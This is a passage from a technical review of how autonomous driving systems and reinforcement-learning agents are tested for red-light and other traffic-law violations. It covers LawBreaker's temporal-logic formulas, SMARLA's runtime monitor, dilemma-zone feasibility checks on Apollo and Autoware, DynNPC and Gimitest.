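A rule such as R1 can be useful even if it doesn't locate the faulty action. Engineers can retrain the agent on episodes that fit the rule. They can also watch for the same abstract states while the agent is working and step in before the fault occurs.

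### From testing to monitoring: SMARLA

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian and Abdellatif, 2023) turns this last idea into a monitor that runs alongside the agent. At each step, the monitor records which abstract states the current episode has passed through, and a random forest estimates the probability of a safety violation. One test used a simulated three-lane motorway, where the agent can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and a violation is a collision within 30 time steps. The simulation has no traffic lights. The monitor also calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability and raises the alarm when the upper end reaches 50%, which gives earlier warnings but also more false ones. Over 1,000 episodes, it predicted 40 of the 59 collisions and raised false alarms in 46 of the 941 safe episodes. On average, the alarm came at about the fourth time step, three steps before the collision.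 On Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, the monitor predicted every violation (99 and 132 respectively), on average 104 and 74 steps ahead.

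## Writing the red-light rule as a formula and searching for violations: LawBreaker

The safety requirements in the STARLA experiments were single conditions, such as a cart staying on its track. A car in a city has to obey dozens of traffic laws, but many tests check only that it reaches its destination without a collision. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) call this check a weak oracle and replace it with traffic law. A tester writes the laws as formulas, and their tool, also called LawBreaker, searches a simulator for scenarios in which a driving system (all the software that drives the car) breaks them.

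A collision check is weak because it doesn't flag a car that runs every red light on empty roads. Whether running a red light causes a crash depends on who happens to be crossing. If one run in a hundred ends in a crash, as in the earlier example, a tester who looks only for crashes misses the other ninety-nine violations.

Adding more measurements doesn't help reveal red-light violations if none of them checks the traffic light. The nuPlan driving benchmark, for example, combines several measurements into one score but doesn't count traffic-light violations. In a *DriveZero* (2026) experiment, adding a red-light term to the training reward cut a policy's rate of red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of its nuPlan scores fell.

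A good oracle also needs a test the car could fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that meets a green light and can drive through without changing its speed. The car passes this test even if it ignores signals.

### "Always" and "eventually"

LawBreaker checks a *trace*, a recorded run stored as a sequence of scenes. Each scene is a snapshot of the ego vehicle, the other road users and the signals at one time step. The tool describes the scene from the driver's position, with variables such as the colour of the light ahead or whether there is a stop line within two metres, so a tester can write a law once and use it on any map. In AVUnit, the scenario language that LawBreaker builds on, testers had to refer to each traffic light by its identifier and rewrite the rule for every map.

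The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measured quantities must behave over time. It has two main operators, which *ScenicRules* (2026) defines as follows:

- G ("always"): G φ is true if the condition φ holds at every step of the interval.
- F ("eventually"): F φ is true if φ holds at one or more steps of the interval.

Here F≤3 means "now or within the next three steps", and G without a number covers the whole trace. LawBreaker measures speed in kilometres per hour, so G(speed < 80) is a speed limit, and F≤3(speed < 0.5) requires the car to be almost stationary by the third step. The arrow means "if … then", so G(red → F≤3(speed < 0.5)) means that whenever the light is red, the car must slow almost to a stop within three steps. This version would require every car in sight of a red light to stop, however far away it is, so the real formula needs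 more conditions.

### Article 38, clause by clause

Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations specifies what drivers must do at a traffic light. In the formulas below, *near* means that the stop line or the junction is at most two metres ahead, and *clear* means that no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. *Moving* means faster than 0.5 km/h and *stopped* means slower than that. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

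On green, vehicles may pass, but turning vehicles must not hinder vehicles going straight or pedestrians who are crossing. The formula is

G( green ∧ near ∧ clear → F≤2 moving )

On yellow, vehicles that have crossed the stop line may continue. Sun and colleagues use two formulas, one for a car that has reached the line and one for a car that is still short of it:

G( yellow ∧ (on the line ∨ in the junction) → F≤2 moving )

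G( yellow ∧ line within 3.5 m ∧ ¬on the line → F≤3 stopped )

On red, vehicles must not pass, except that a vehicle turning right may do so if it doesn't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians:

G( red ∧ near ∧ ¬turning right → F≤3 stopped )

G( red ∧ near ∧ turning right ∧ clear → F≤2 moving )

A trace complies with Article 38 only if all five formulas are true.

Article 38 allows a car to go on green and, when it can, to turn right on red, but the formulas require it to do both. LawBreaker therefore records a violation when a car waits at a green light with nothing in its way, or waits at a red light when it could turn right, although the article forbids neither.

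The formulas also omit the ban on hindering others. If a car turns right on red into the path of a pedestrian, the first red formula doesn't apply because the car is turning right, and the second doesn't apply because the way isn't clear. The car therefore satisfies both formulas while doing what the article prohibits. *μDrive* (2024), a later study that reused LawBreaker's checker, reports two scenarios in which cars crashed after failing to yield at a junction. The checker missed these violations because it can't handle complex priority rules.

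### Three traces through the red-light formula

The first red formula should catch a car driving straight through a red light. Its deadlines are in time steps, but the paper doesn't give the length of a step, so the constructed traces below assume half a second per step. The light is red throughout, and negative distances mean the car has passed the line.

| Trace | Distance to the line at each step (m) | Speed (km/h) | Violation reported? |
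|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops | 1.25, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.6, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| It stops, then drives over the line | 1.0, 0.75, 0, −1.25, −3.0 | 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.8, 14.4 | yes |
| It passes at 40 km/h | 3.0, −2.6, −8.1 | 40, 40, 40 | no |

The formula gives the right answer for the car that stops. It also detects the violation by the car that stops and then sets off, because "always" restarts the three-step deadline in every scene. That car is moving 0.75 metres from the line in the second scene, and it doesn't slow down again in the next three. A tool that checked only whether the car had stopped at some point would have missed the violation.

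The formula misses the car at 40 km/h because no recorded scene shows it near the line. The car travels 5.6 metres in each half-second step, while the zone in which the formula applies is only two metres long. In about 36% of such runs, a scene would fall inside the zone and the formula would detect the violation. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car would travel 1.1 metres per step and the formula would detect the violation every time. If the steps are long, the formula can also miss the car that stops first. With steps of 1.5 seconds, the next scene after the standstill would show the car already over the line.

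Even with short steps, the formula can miss a violation, because it requires the car to stop but not to stop *before the line*. Suppose a car is one metre from the line at 32 km/h and brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. It stops a second and a half later, almost six metres past the line. That is within three half-second steps, so the car satisfies the formula while standing in the junction on red.

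The same research group later changed the distance condition. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) requires the distance to the stop line to be less than two metres and lets it become negative once the car has crossed. The condition then remains true in the first scene after the line, so the rule catches the car travelling at 40 km/h. The rule still misses the car that brakes to a halt in the junction. The flag described earlier, which stores the colour of the light as the front bumper crosses the line, would catch that car too.

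### How nearly a formula was violated

A true-or-false verdict can't guide a search, because if 20 scenarios all end without a violation, it doesn't show which came closest to one. Signal temporal logic therefore also lets a formula be evaluated as a number, called its *robustness*. For a comparison, this is the margin, so speed < 80 has a robustness of 5 when the speed is 75. "And" takes the lowest robustness among its parts, and "or" takes the highest. "Always" takes the lowest over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "not" reverses the sign.

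The REDriver paper applies this to the red-light formula in an example where a car approaches a light that is about to change. The score in each row covers the trace up to that moment.

| Time (s) | Light | Distance to the line (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | 44.00 | 42.00 |
| 2 | yellow | 30.66 | 28.66 |
| 4 | yellow | 19.17 | 17.17 |
| 6 | yellow | 8.15 | 6.15 |
| 8 | red | −0.75 | 0 |

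At six seconds, the car is 8.15 metres from the line. The rule applies only within two metres of the line, so the score is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15, the car's distance in metres from the zone where it could break the rule. At eight seconds, the car has crossed on red at about 14 km/h, and the score is 0, which counts as a violation.

The score is only a crude measure of how close a car comes to a violation. The formula treats "the light is red" as an equation, which scores at most 0, when it holds exactly. The red-light formula's score therefore can't go below 0, and a car that runs the light at 40 km/h gets the same score as one that creeps over the line. The calculation also takes the minimum or maximum of values in different units, so it compares metres with speeds and with the code numbers for colours. In the REDriver example, green is 1, yellow is 0 and red is 2. For a car one metre from the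 line, yellow therefore scores as further from a violation than green, even though yellow comes just before red.

### Choosing the next test

LawBreaker's search is a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs and checks for failures. It first lists the ways a formula can be false. In G((a ∨ b) → c), for example, a means the stop line is near, b means the junction is near, and c means the car stops in time. This rule is broken if, at some moment, a is true and c is false, or b is true and c is false. The fuzzer treats these two cases as separate targets. Sun and colleagues call the share of targets that the tests have hit *violation coverage*.

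The same procedure gives nine targets for Article 38 and 82 targets for all the testable laws together. Some are near-duplicates. Where the stop line is at the edge of the junction, running a single red light can hit both targets in the example.

The search then runs as follows:

1. The fuzzer generates 20 random scenarios and runs the driving system in each.
2. For every target not yet hit, it calculates how close each trace came. It scores the violation instead of the law, so the signs are reversed and a score of 0 or more is a hit. With a limit of 80 km/h, a top speed of 85 scores 85 − 80 = 5.
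3. When a trace hits a target, the fuzzer saves the scenario and removes the target from the list. For each remaining target, it keeps the scenario that has come closest so far.
4. It picks parents from these scenarios, favouring those with high scores, and combines and alters them to produce the next 20.

LawBreaker uses a genetic algorithm, as STARLA does, but applies it to the set-up of a test rather than to recordings of what the car did. The driving system drives through every candidate from the beginning, so there is no need to check whether a spliced episode could really happen. However, every candidate requires a full simulation.

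The fuzzer can alter positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather and the types of vehicle and pedestrian, but not signal timing. To make a car arrive at a yellow light instead of a green one, it has to move the car's starting point or put slower traffic in the car's way.

Removing a target after one hit spreads the search over many kinds of violation, which helps engineers who want a varied list of problems. It also means the results give no estimate of how often the car runs red lights.

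### What the search found in Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles, so the tests exercised its planning more than its perception. The researchers specified 24 laws that the simulator could test, most of which are clauses rather than whole articles, and Apollo violated 14 of them. Those 14 come from eight articles and include the green-, yellow- and red-light clauses of Article 38.

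The searches also produced 173 test cases with accidents, 77 for Apollo 5.0 and 96 for Apollo 6.0. Each version had four runs in each of three scenarios, and a run was limited to 420 tests, the 20 initial ones plus 20 generations of 20. If every run reached that limit, fewer than 2% of about 10,000 tests produced an accident. None of the tests in which Apollo 5.0 violated the red-light clause included an accident, so a check for collisions alone would have missed those violations.

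Sun and colleagues describe two failures at yellow lights. In one, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated so long that it crossed on red. This broke both the formula for yellow lights, which required it to move, and the formula for red lights, which required it to stop. In the other, the car had enough room to stop but rushed through on yellow and caused an accident.

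Breaking the yellow formula doesn't by itself show that a car had room to stop. The formula applies to any car within 3.5 metres of the line, and a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 23 km/h or less. A car travelling at 40 km/h, three metres from the line when the light changes, breaks the formula whether it brakes or not.

Apollo 6.0 broke more laws than Apollo 5.0 and had more accidents. Sun and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive driving, which they link to version 6.0's use of a deep-learning model for its decisions. Version 5.0 relied entirely on handwritten code. Their explanation is plausible, but comparing two releases can't separate the effect of the learned model from that of Baidu's other changes.

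The LawBreaker paper used 420 randomly generated scenarios as a baseline and counted how many of the 82 targets each method hit. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Scenario | Apollo version | LawBreaker | Random generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with lights | 5.0 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| T-junction with lights | 6.0 | 25 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow and stationary vehicles | 5.0 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
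| Overtaking slow and stationary vehicles | 6.0 | 25 | 20.25 |
| Two-way junction with lights | 5.0 | 24.5 | 23.75 |
| Two-way junction with lights | 6.0 | 23.5 | 18.75 |

LawBreaker did better in every row, by 3% to 25%. With four runs per method, the smaller differences could be luck. At the T-junction with Apollo 6.0, one random run hit 26 targets, beating two of LawBreaker's four runs. Most of the benefit thus comes from how the laws are written down, which the random tests shared, rather than from the search.

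The simulator may have caused some violations, for instance through delays in its messages to Apollo. Sun and colleagues repeated each reported problem at least three times and judged Apollo on the same information it had received, but they accept that they can't rule out the simulator as a cause.

### What the formulas add to the law

Article 38 doesn't mention three steps, two metres or 0.5 km/h. Sun and colleagues added these numbers because a program can't apply the rule without them, and they let users change them. These choices can decide whether a car passes. A car that needs four steps to stop fails with a deadline of three steps but passes with a deadline of five. The length of a step matters as much. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, almost any car still rolling gently towards the line would fail a three-step deadline. The speed below which a car counts as stopped also differs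 between papers. It is 0.5 km/h in LawBreaker and 0.5 m/s, which is 3.6 times as high, in the later REDriver.

In practice, the person who writes the formula decides. This is reasonable when engineers are looking for defects, because they can examine a doubtful case and dismiss it. It is harder to defend if a regulator uses the results to approve a car, or if a manufacturer sets the numbers for its own product.

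Other researchers consult lawyers before writing formulas. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined" and propose a legal study as part of the method. A project reported in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) did this with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. The partners legally clarified the terms of the German road traffic rules for motorway driving where they could, then formalised 111 of the rules. Legal advice can settle what "hinder" means, but it is less likely to produce a specific number of time steps, because courts judge such matters case by case.

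Some traffic laws can't be written as formulas. Sun and colleagues consider Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, too vague to express. Other laws, such as the rules for arrow-shaped lights, could be expressed but not tested, because LGSVL didn't support those lights. New formulas also have to be written for every country and every change in the law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise handwritten formulas as laborious and expensive to maintain, and instead use a language model to derive driving requirements from the legal text.

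The duty to move on green has the greatest effect on how to read the results. Sun and colleagues class some of Apollo's violations as inefficiency, including standing still at a green light. They are right that a car blocking a junction is a problem, and a car that hesitates on yellow can end up crossing on red. But a total that includes inefficiency violations doesn't measure dangerous driving, so a tester interested in red lights has to look at the red formula separately.

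### Later tests of law compliance

Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 date from 2019 and 2020, so the results are weak evidence about the systems now on the road. Later versions of Apollo still broke the same formulas. In the REDriver study, Apollo 7.0 complied with Article 38 in 40, 18 and 45 of 100 runs at three junctions. LawBreaker had generated the scenarios to provoke violations, so these aren't normal failure rates. At the first two junctions, Apollo failed by being too cautious on green. REDriver, which corrects the car's planned path shortly before a predicted violation, raised compliance to as many as 99 and 96 runs at those junctions, but to only 55 at the third, where traffic was heavy.

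*FixDrive* (2025) used LawBreaker's formulas on Apollo 9.0, which had a pass rate of 20% in one scenario at a traffic light. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 8.0 in another simulator, CARLA, against 81 formulas from Chinese traffic law. The ROMAN tool, which generates scenarios with a neural network, found violations of all 81. LawBreaker missed between four and nine, depending on the type of junction. It sometimes gave a vehicle the same trajectory in different scenarios, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a genetic search that settles too early on similar candidates. The comparison is not entirely even, since they trained ROMAN on 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated.

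Research of this kind has been slow to adopt newer software. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) presents SLaFE, which uses a language model to help generate scenarios, but still tests Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL.

Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated driving systems from research institutions in a Chinese competition, where real vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The 15 scenarios were designed to induce violations. Of the 20 systems, 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to road users with priority, such as pedestrians on a crossing or emergency vehicles. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The two main weaknesses Jian and colleagues identify are lane markings and priority, not red lights.

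For newer learned policies, *RedLight-VLA* (2026) reports red-light behaviour separately. It compares each model's planned path with recorded driving, and no model controls a car. The baseline model planned to overshoot the line at 7.3% of red lights. Extra training on traffic lights reduced this to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to about 4%. A formula that penalises both errors equally, as LawBreaker's version of Article 38 does, could rate the retrained model as worse.

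## When a red-light violation is the driving system's own fault

A recording of a car crossing the line on red shows a failure, but not whether a fault in the driving system caused it. Violating LawBreaker's yellow-light formula doesn't prove a fault either, because a car can be too close to the line to obey it. Retraining the policy won't prevent violations that no policy could avoid.

### A car caught by a yellow light

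Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the light ahead turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 3 seconds, and the car takes 1 second to react. At constant speed it covers 60 metres before the light turns red, so it can cross the line in time if the line is within that distance. To stop, it needs the 20 metres it travels while reacting plus its braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the total is 20 + 400/6 = 86.7 metres.

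A car 70 metres from the line can then neither reach it before the light turns red nor stop before it. If the car keeps its speed, it arrives half a second too late, and if it brakes, it stops almost 17 metres past the line. Traffic engineers call the stretch of road where this happens a dilemma zone. Its length depends on how hard the car brakes.

| Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Where the car can neither stop nor cross in time |
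|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.7 | 60 to 86.7 m from the line |
| 4 | 70.0 | 60 to 70 m from the line |
| 5 | 60.0 | nowhere |
| 6 | 53.3 | nowhere |

Whether the car at 70 metres could have avoided the violation therefore depends on how hard it is required to brake. From the same recording, a tester who expects cars to brake at 4 m/s² will call the violation avoidable, though only just, while one who accepts nothing harsher than 3 m/s² will call it unavoidable. Harder braking is less comfortable and gives the driver behind less time to react, so somebody has to decide how much to require.

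Whether the policy is at fault also depends on how far back the tester looks. At 12 m/s (43 km/h), a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop and covers 36 metres during the yellow, so the dilemma zone disappears. A policy that slowed to 12 m/s before every green light would never be caught in that zone, so in that sense all these violations are avoidable. But few people would want cars to drive like that on a 72 km/h road. The alternative is to lengthen the yellow to about 4.3 seconds, which is the responsibility of whoever sets the signals.

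### Calculating the safe options first

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) build this kind of calculation into the test in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They work out in advance whether the car has a safe option, and blame the driving system for a violation only if the car had one. They tested four open-source systems: Apollo 8.0, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

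The calculation needs three functions for each system:

- B(v) is the distance the car needs to brake to a standstill from speed v.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x if it accelerates from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached by then.

Let x be the car's distance from the junction, c the length of its path through the junction, and f the free space between the far side and the next vehicle. The light is yellow for y seconds, after which all the lights at the junction are red for r seconds before the side road gets green. The car can stop safely if B(v) ≤ x. It can cross safely if all three of these conditions hold:

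AT(v, x) ≤ y

AT(v, x + c) ≤ y + r

B(AV(v, x + c)) ≤ f

The car must reach the junction before its light turns red, leave it before the side road's light turns green, and still be able to stop if the next vehicle is stationary. In the experiments, c was 24 metres, y was 3 seconds and r was 2 seconds.

For example, Apollo needs 17.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the light turns yellow when the car is exactly that far from the junction, it can either stop or accelerate through. If it accelerates, it reaches the junction after about 1.6 seconds and leaves it after about 3.3 (interpolated from the published figures), both within the limits. It is then travelling at about 15 m/s and needs 32.2 metres to stop, so both options are safe if there is that much free space beyond the junction.

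Li and colleagues concentrate their tests on such borderline cases, which they call critical configurations. They start the car at exactly its stopping distance, turn the light yellow at the next time step, and vary the free space around the critical value, here 32.2 metres. They assume that if a well-designed system crosses safely with a certain amount of space, it will also cross safely with more. If this is true, a system that passes the critical case doesn't need most of the easier tests.

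The oracle checks every time step against a list of safety properties. Property p3 prohibits entering the junction on red, and p4 prohibits being in the junction while a side light is green. A car that enters on yellow but moves too slowly to clear the junction before a side light turns green satisfies p3 but breaks p4. A car that brakes too late on red and stops in the junction breaks p3, but LawBreaker's red-light formula could miss this violation.

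### What Autoware did

| Speed when the light changes (m/s) | Distance to the junction (m) | Critical free space beyond it (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | crossing in time is impossible | waits in all 9 tests |
| 5 | 4.8 | 11.7 | breaks p4 with 0 to 45 m of space (4 tests), crosses safely with 50 m or more (9 tests) |
| 10 | 14.8 | 22.7 | breaks p4 with 0 to 10 m (2 tests), crosses safely with 15 m or more (11 tests) |
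| 15 | 29.8 | 40.0 | breaks p4 with 0 to 5 m (2 tests), crosses safely with 10 m or more (10 tests) |
| 20 | 49.8 | 60.3 | breaks p3 and p4 with 0 to 5 m (2 tests), crosses safely with 10 m or more (11 tests) |

(For the last speed, the paper's text gives a critical space of 40.0 metres, but the 60.3 in its table fits the formula.)

Autoware would need more than 7 seconds to clear the junction from a standstill at the line, but the signals allow only 5. No policy could cross in time, so waiting is the only correct choice, and Autoware waited in all nine tests. A tester who expected progress from every run would have marked these tests as failures.

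The failures at 5 m/s are harder to excuse. With 45 metres of free space, almost four times the critical value, the car could have cleared the junction in about 4.3 seconds at full acceleration, or stopped. Autoware set off without accelerating enough and was still in the junction when the side road got its green light.

In two tests at 20 m/s, Autoware ran the red light. It tried to cross even though a vehicle was at most five metres beyond the junction. At a constant 20 m/s, it would have reached the junction in 2.5 seconds, before the light turned red, but it slowed down for the vehicle ahead and arrived too late. Li and colleagues hold the system responsible because it could have stopped at the line.

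Autoware also crossed safely in several tests where the free space was well below the critical value. At 20 m/s, it crossed with 10 metres of free space, although the formula gives a critical value of 60.3 metres. The formula assumes full acceleration throughout the crossing and a stationary vehicle on the far side, and a car that accelerates more gently needs less space. Free space below the critical value therefore doesn't prove that crossing was unsafe. The two time limits are stricter, because no car can cover the distance faster than at full acceleration.

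### Apollo, CARLA and LGSVL

| System | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (m) | Tests | Waited safely | Crossed safely | Entered on red | Broke only other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 50.0 | 61 | 12 | 32 | 4 | 13 |
| Autoware | 49.8 | 60 | 9 | 41 | 2 | 8 |
| CARLA | 26.0 | 56 | 32 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| LGSVL | 5.0 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |

Apollo needs about 5.4 seconds to clear the junction from a standstill, slightly more than the signals allow. Unlike Autoware, it set off anyway, in all nine tests, and broke p4 each time. At 5 m/s, it waited in every test, even with 320 metres of free space. Its four red-light runs all started at 20 m/s, with a vehicle at most 30 metres beyond the junction. Li and colleagues attribute Apollo's violations to its failure to account for signal timing.

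CARLA's autopilot committed no violations. At 10 m/s and above it always stopped, even when it had enough space to cross safely. LGSVL's autopilot failed every test. It accelerated while the light was green, then detected yellow one time step later and braked, too late to stop before the junction. When it started at 15 m/s or less, it stopped inside the junction and waited for the next green.

LGSVL started at exactly its stopping distance, so after a single step of acceleration on green it could no longer stop in time. Its mistake was to brake anyway instead of driving on. From a standstill it can cover the 24 metres in less than two seconds, so it could have left the junction long before the side road got green. The test therefore seems fair, even though accelerating on green is normal.

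Of the 230 traffic-light tests, 80 revealed a violation, but only six of those involved entering on red, all at 20 m/s. An oracle that checked only for red-light running would have missed the other 74. These counts can't be used to estimate how often the systems fail in traffic, because the researchers added tests wherever the behaviour changed from waiting to crossing.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

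The calculation uses each system's own braking and acceleration, so the four systems faced different tests. At 20 m/s, the light changed 50 metres before the junction in Apollo's test and 5 metres before it in LGSVL's. Stopping from that speed in 5 metres takes an average deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. CARLA's autopilot reaches a deceleration of 15.6 m/s² when it stops from 5 m/s. Li and colleagues call both systems unrealistic and consider such results of limited value, so CARLA's clean record isn't good evidence of safe driving.

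The researchers could calculate the three functions for Apollo and Autoware from their published limits. CARLA's autopilot has no published limits, so they measured its stopping distance by placing an obstacle further and further ahead until the car stopped without hitting it. A tester would have to do something similar with a learned driving policy, but this measures the policy along with the brakes. If a policy brakes late, its measured stopping distance is longer, and the test starts it further from the light. A policy that never brakes has no stopping distance, so the method can't count its failure to stop as a fault. Measuring the car under a direct command for full braking would be better.

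The condition for stopping also omits reaction time. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 50 metres from the line and needs 50 metres to stop, braking half a second late will leave it 10 metres into the junction. This particularly affects the six red-light runs, because the vehicle beyond the junction also made crossing risky. A tester who allows for some delay might conclude that these cars had no safe option. However, Li and colleagues classify all six runs as attempts to cross, so late braking doesn't explain them.

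Speed and distance may not be enough to tell whether a car can stop. Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop from 15 m/s if it has only just begun to brake. If it has been braking since 20 m/s and has slowed to 15, it needs only another 20.4 metres, because it builds up its braking force gradually. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 25 metres from the line, can therefore stop in the second case but not the first. To find the last moment in a recording when the car could have stopped, a tester needs to know how hard it was already braking.

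The assumption that more space never makes things worse was wrong for Apollo. When it had to merge into a main road at 15 m/s, it often went ahead safely with another car 65 to 85 metres away, but waited when that car was 90 to 150 metres away. Passing a critical test therefore doesn't guarantee that Apollo will behave well in easier ones. Li and colleagues say that such anomalies make systematic testing extremely difficult, and argue for conventionally designed decision-making, with AI used only for perception. The LGSVL results are a reason for caution about that proposal, because explicit equations govern that autopilot's speed and it still failed all 53 traffic-light tests.

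### Other vehicles that behave reasonably

In the traffic-light tests, whether a violation is the driving system's own fault depends on whether the car had enough time and space to stop. When a test ends in a collision, another vehicle may have made it unavoidable. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study whose tool generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours. That study's researchers examined the violations by hand and traced every one to the other vehicles.

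Lu and colleagues give three typical examples. A vehicle drives into the back of the stationary ego vehicle, another cuts in abruptly just ahead of it, and a third runs a red light at high speed and hits the ego vehicle as it crosses on green. They argue that most search tools produce such cases because the tools fix the other vehicles' trajectories before the simulation starts. A vehicle on a fixed trajectory keeps going even if the light has turned red or the ego vehicle has stopped in front of it.

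The tool DynNPC lets the other vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the simulation, in response to the traffic signals and the ego vehicle's behaviour. They can yield, overtake or drive adversarially, within certain rules. A vehicle may slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 metres ahead, and it must show its brake lights. A vehicle behind the ego vehicle in the same lane must keep 30 metres away and may not accelerate beyond the ego vehicle's speed. All of these vehicles must obey traffic lights and may not cross a solid line to change lanes. A genetic algorithm searches over the rest of the scenario, and the scenario format includes the weather, the time of day, the ego vehicle's route and the timing of the signals.

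The fixed distance of 30 metres doesn't always leave the ego vehicle enough room to stop. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², the limit that Lu and colleagues give for Apollo. It stops after 25 metres, which leaves the ego vehicle 55 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², the limit that Li and colleagues use for the same version of Apollo, the ego vehicle needs 53.3 metres and just avoids a collision. At 25 m/s, it has about 69 metres but needs 77. If it can also brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 64 metres at the higher speed and stops in time.

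Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 in the LGSVL simulator and compared DynNPC with four other search tools: AV-Fuzzer, AutoFuzz, CRISCO and BehAVExplor. In 12 hours, DynNPC found the most violations caused by the ego vehicle, both on straight roads and at crossroads. The share of reported violations that the ego vehicle caused was 125% higher on average than for the other tools, a relative increase equivalent to going from 20% to 45%. DynNPC also found at least 40% more distinct patterns of such violations and took 82% less time to find the first one. These figures cover every kind of violation the ego vehicle caused, so they don't show how well DynNPC finds red-light runs.

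Whether other vehicles drive reasonably matters less for red-light violations than for collisions, because other vehicles rarely force a car through a red light. Signal timing matters more. If a scenario has a very short yellow, a car may be unable to stop in time or cross before the light turns red. The rules for the other vehicles don't prevent this, so a tester would still need to calculate the stopping distance.

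The rules also exclude some situations that a driving system should handle. People run red lights, and a careful driver with a green light can sometimes see them coming and brake. Lu and colleagues agree that a driving system should behave safely around rule-breakers, and object only to demands it can't meet. But if every other vehicle obeys the signals, the tests can't show whether the ego vehicle would brake for one that doesn't.

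Fault is also difficult to assign from the collision itself. Lu and colleagues note that the driver behind is generally responsible for a rear-end collision, and the oracle in the four-system study assigns fault to the vehicle whose front end hits the other. At a junction with a yield sign, Autoware set off, then stopped in the path of an approaching car. The car had no room to brake and hit Autoware, so the front-end rule would assign fault to the wrong vehicle. Li and colleagues nevertheless count accidents like this among Autoware's defects.

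### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

A tester doesn't always need to calculate stopping distances or judge other drivers to show that a failure was avoidable. If a policy handles a difficult situation but fails in an easier version of it, it could have handled the easier one too. Eniser and colleagues proposed this definition of a bug in 2022, and *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) applies it with an open-source tool for testing reinforcement learning policies.

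This is a form of metamorphic testing, with a relation based on difficulty instead of equal outputs. Gross and colleagues write the general form of a metamorphic relation as

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

where P is the policy and x and y are two test inputs. If the inputs are related in the way rᵢ describes, the results must be related in the way rₒ describes. For this method, rᵢ means that y is an easier version of x, and rₒ means that if the policy succeeds on x, it also succeeds on y. A pair of runs that breaks the relation reveals a bug.

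Most reinforcement learning simulators have one function that starts a new episode and another that advances it by a step. Gimitest intercepts both, so a tester can change the starting state without rewriting the simulator. For Cart-Pole, Gross and colleagues made the task easier by starting the pole closer to vertical. They found over 100 bugs, typically in episodes with large or negative starting angles and positions. They suggest that retraining or repairing the policy could make it more robust, but did not try this.

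The method relies on the tester knowing which of two situations is easier, and even in Cart-Pole this isn't always obvious. Suppose the pole leans to the left and is swinging back to the right. If the tester moves it closer to vertical but leaves its speed unchanged, it will swing further to the right and may be harder to balance. A failure in the supposedly easier test would then be weak evidence of a fault in the policy.

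Yellow lights can mislead testers in the same way. Starting farther from the line gives the car more room to stop, but it doesn't always make the test easier. In the first example, with braking at 3 m/s², a car 55 metres away crosses in 2.75 seconds, before the light turns red, while a car 70 metres away can neither cross in time nor stop. A tester who treated 70 metres as the easier case would report a bug where no policy could have succeeded.

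Lengthening the yellow is a more reliable way to make the test easier. Any plan that avoids entering on red with a 3-second yellow also works with a 4-second one, whether the car stops or drives on. If a policy succeeds with the shorter yellow but runs the light with the longer one, the tester can conclude that the mistake was avoidable without knowing how well the car brakes.

The published results for Apollo include a failure of this kind. When Apollo approached the changing light at 10 m/s with a vehicle 10 metres beyond the junction, it waited. With the vehicle 15 or 20 metres beyond, it drove on and was still in the junction when the side road's light turned green. At 25 metres or more, it crossed safely. Apollo could still have waited when it had the extra space, so under the definition by Eniser and colleagues, it has a bug at 15 and 20 metres. Li and colleagues note more generally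 that a system could avoid such faults by staying cautious until it is safe to go.

Gross and colleagues have not yet tried Gimitest with CARLA or other separate driving simulators, so the tool's bug count comes from a much simpler task. In traffic, a tester would have to repeat both runs, because a single success on the hard test could be luck.

### Which defects each approach would miss

A policy that runs every red light would have no bugs under the metamorphic definition, because it never passes the hard test. The feasibility calculation would easily catch this policy, provided the tester measured the car's brakes separately. Gross and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for a policy to be correct but doesn't prove that it is.

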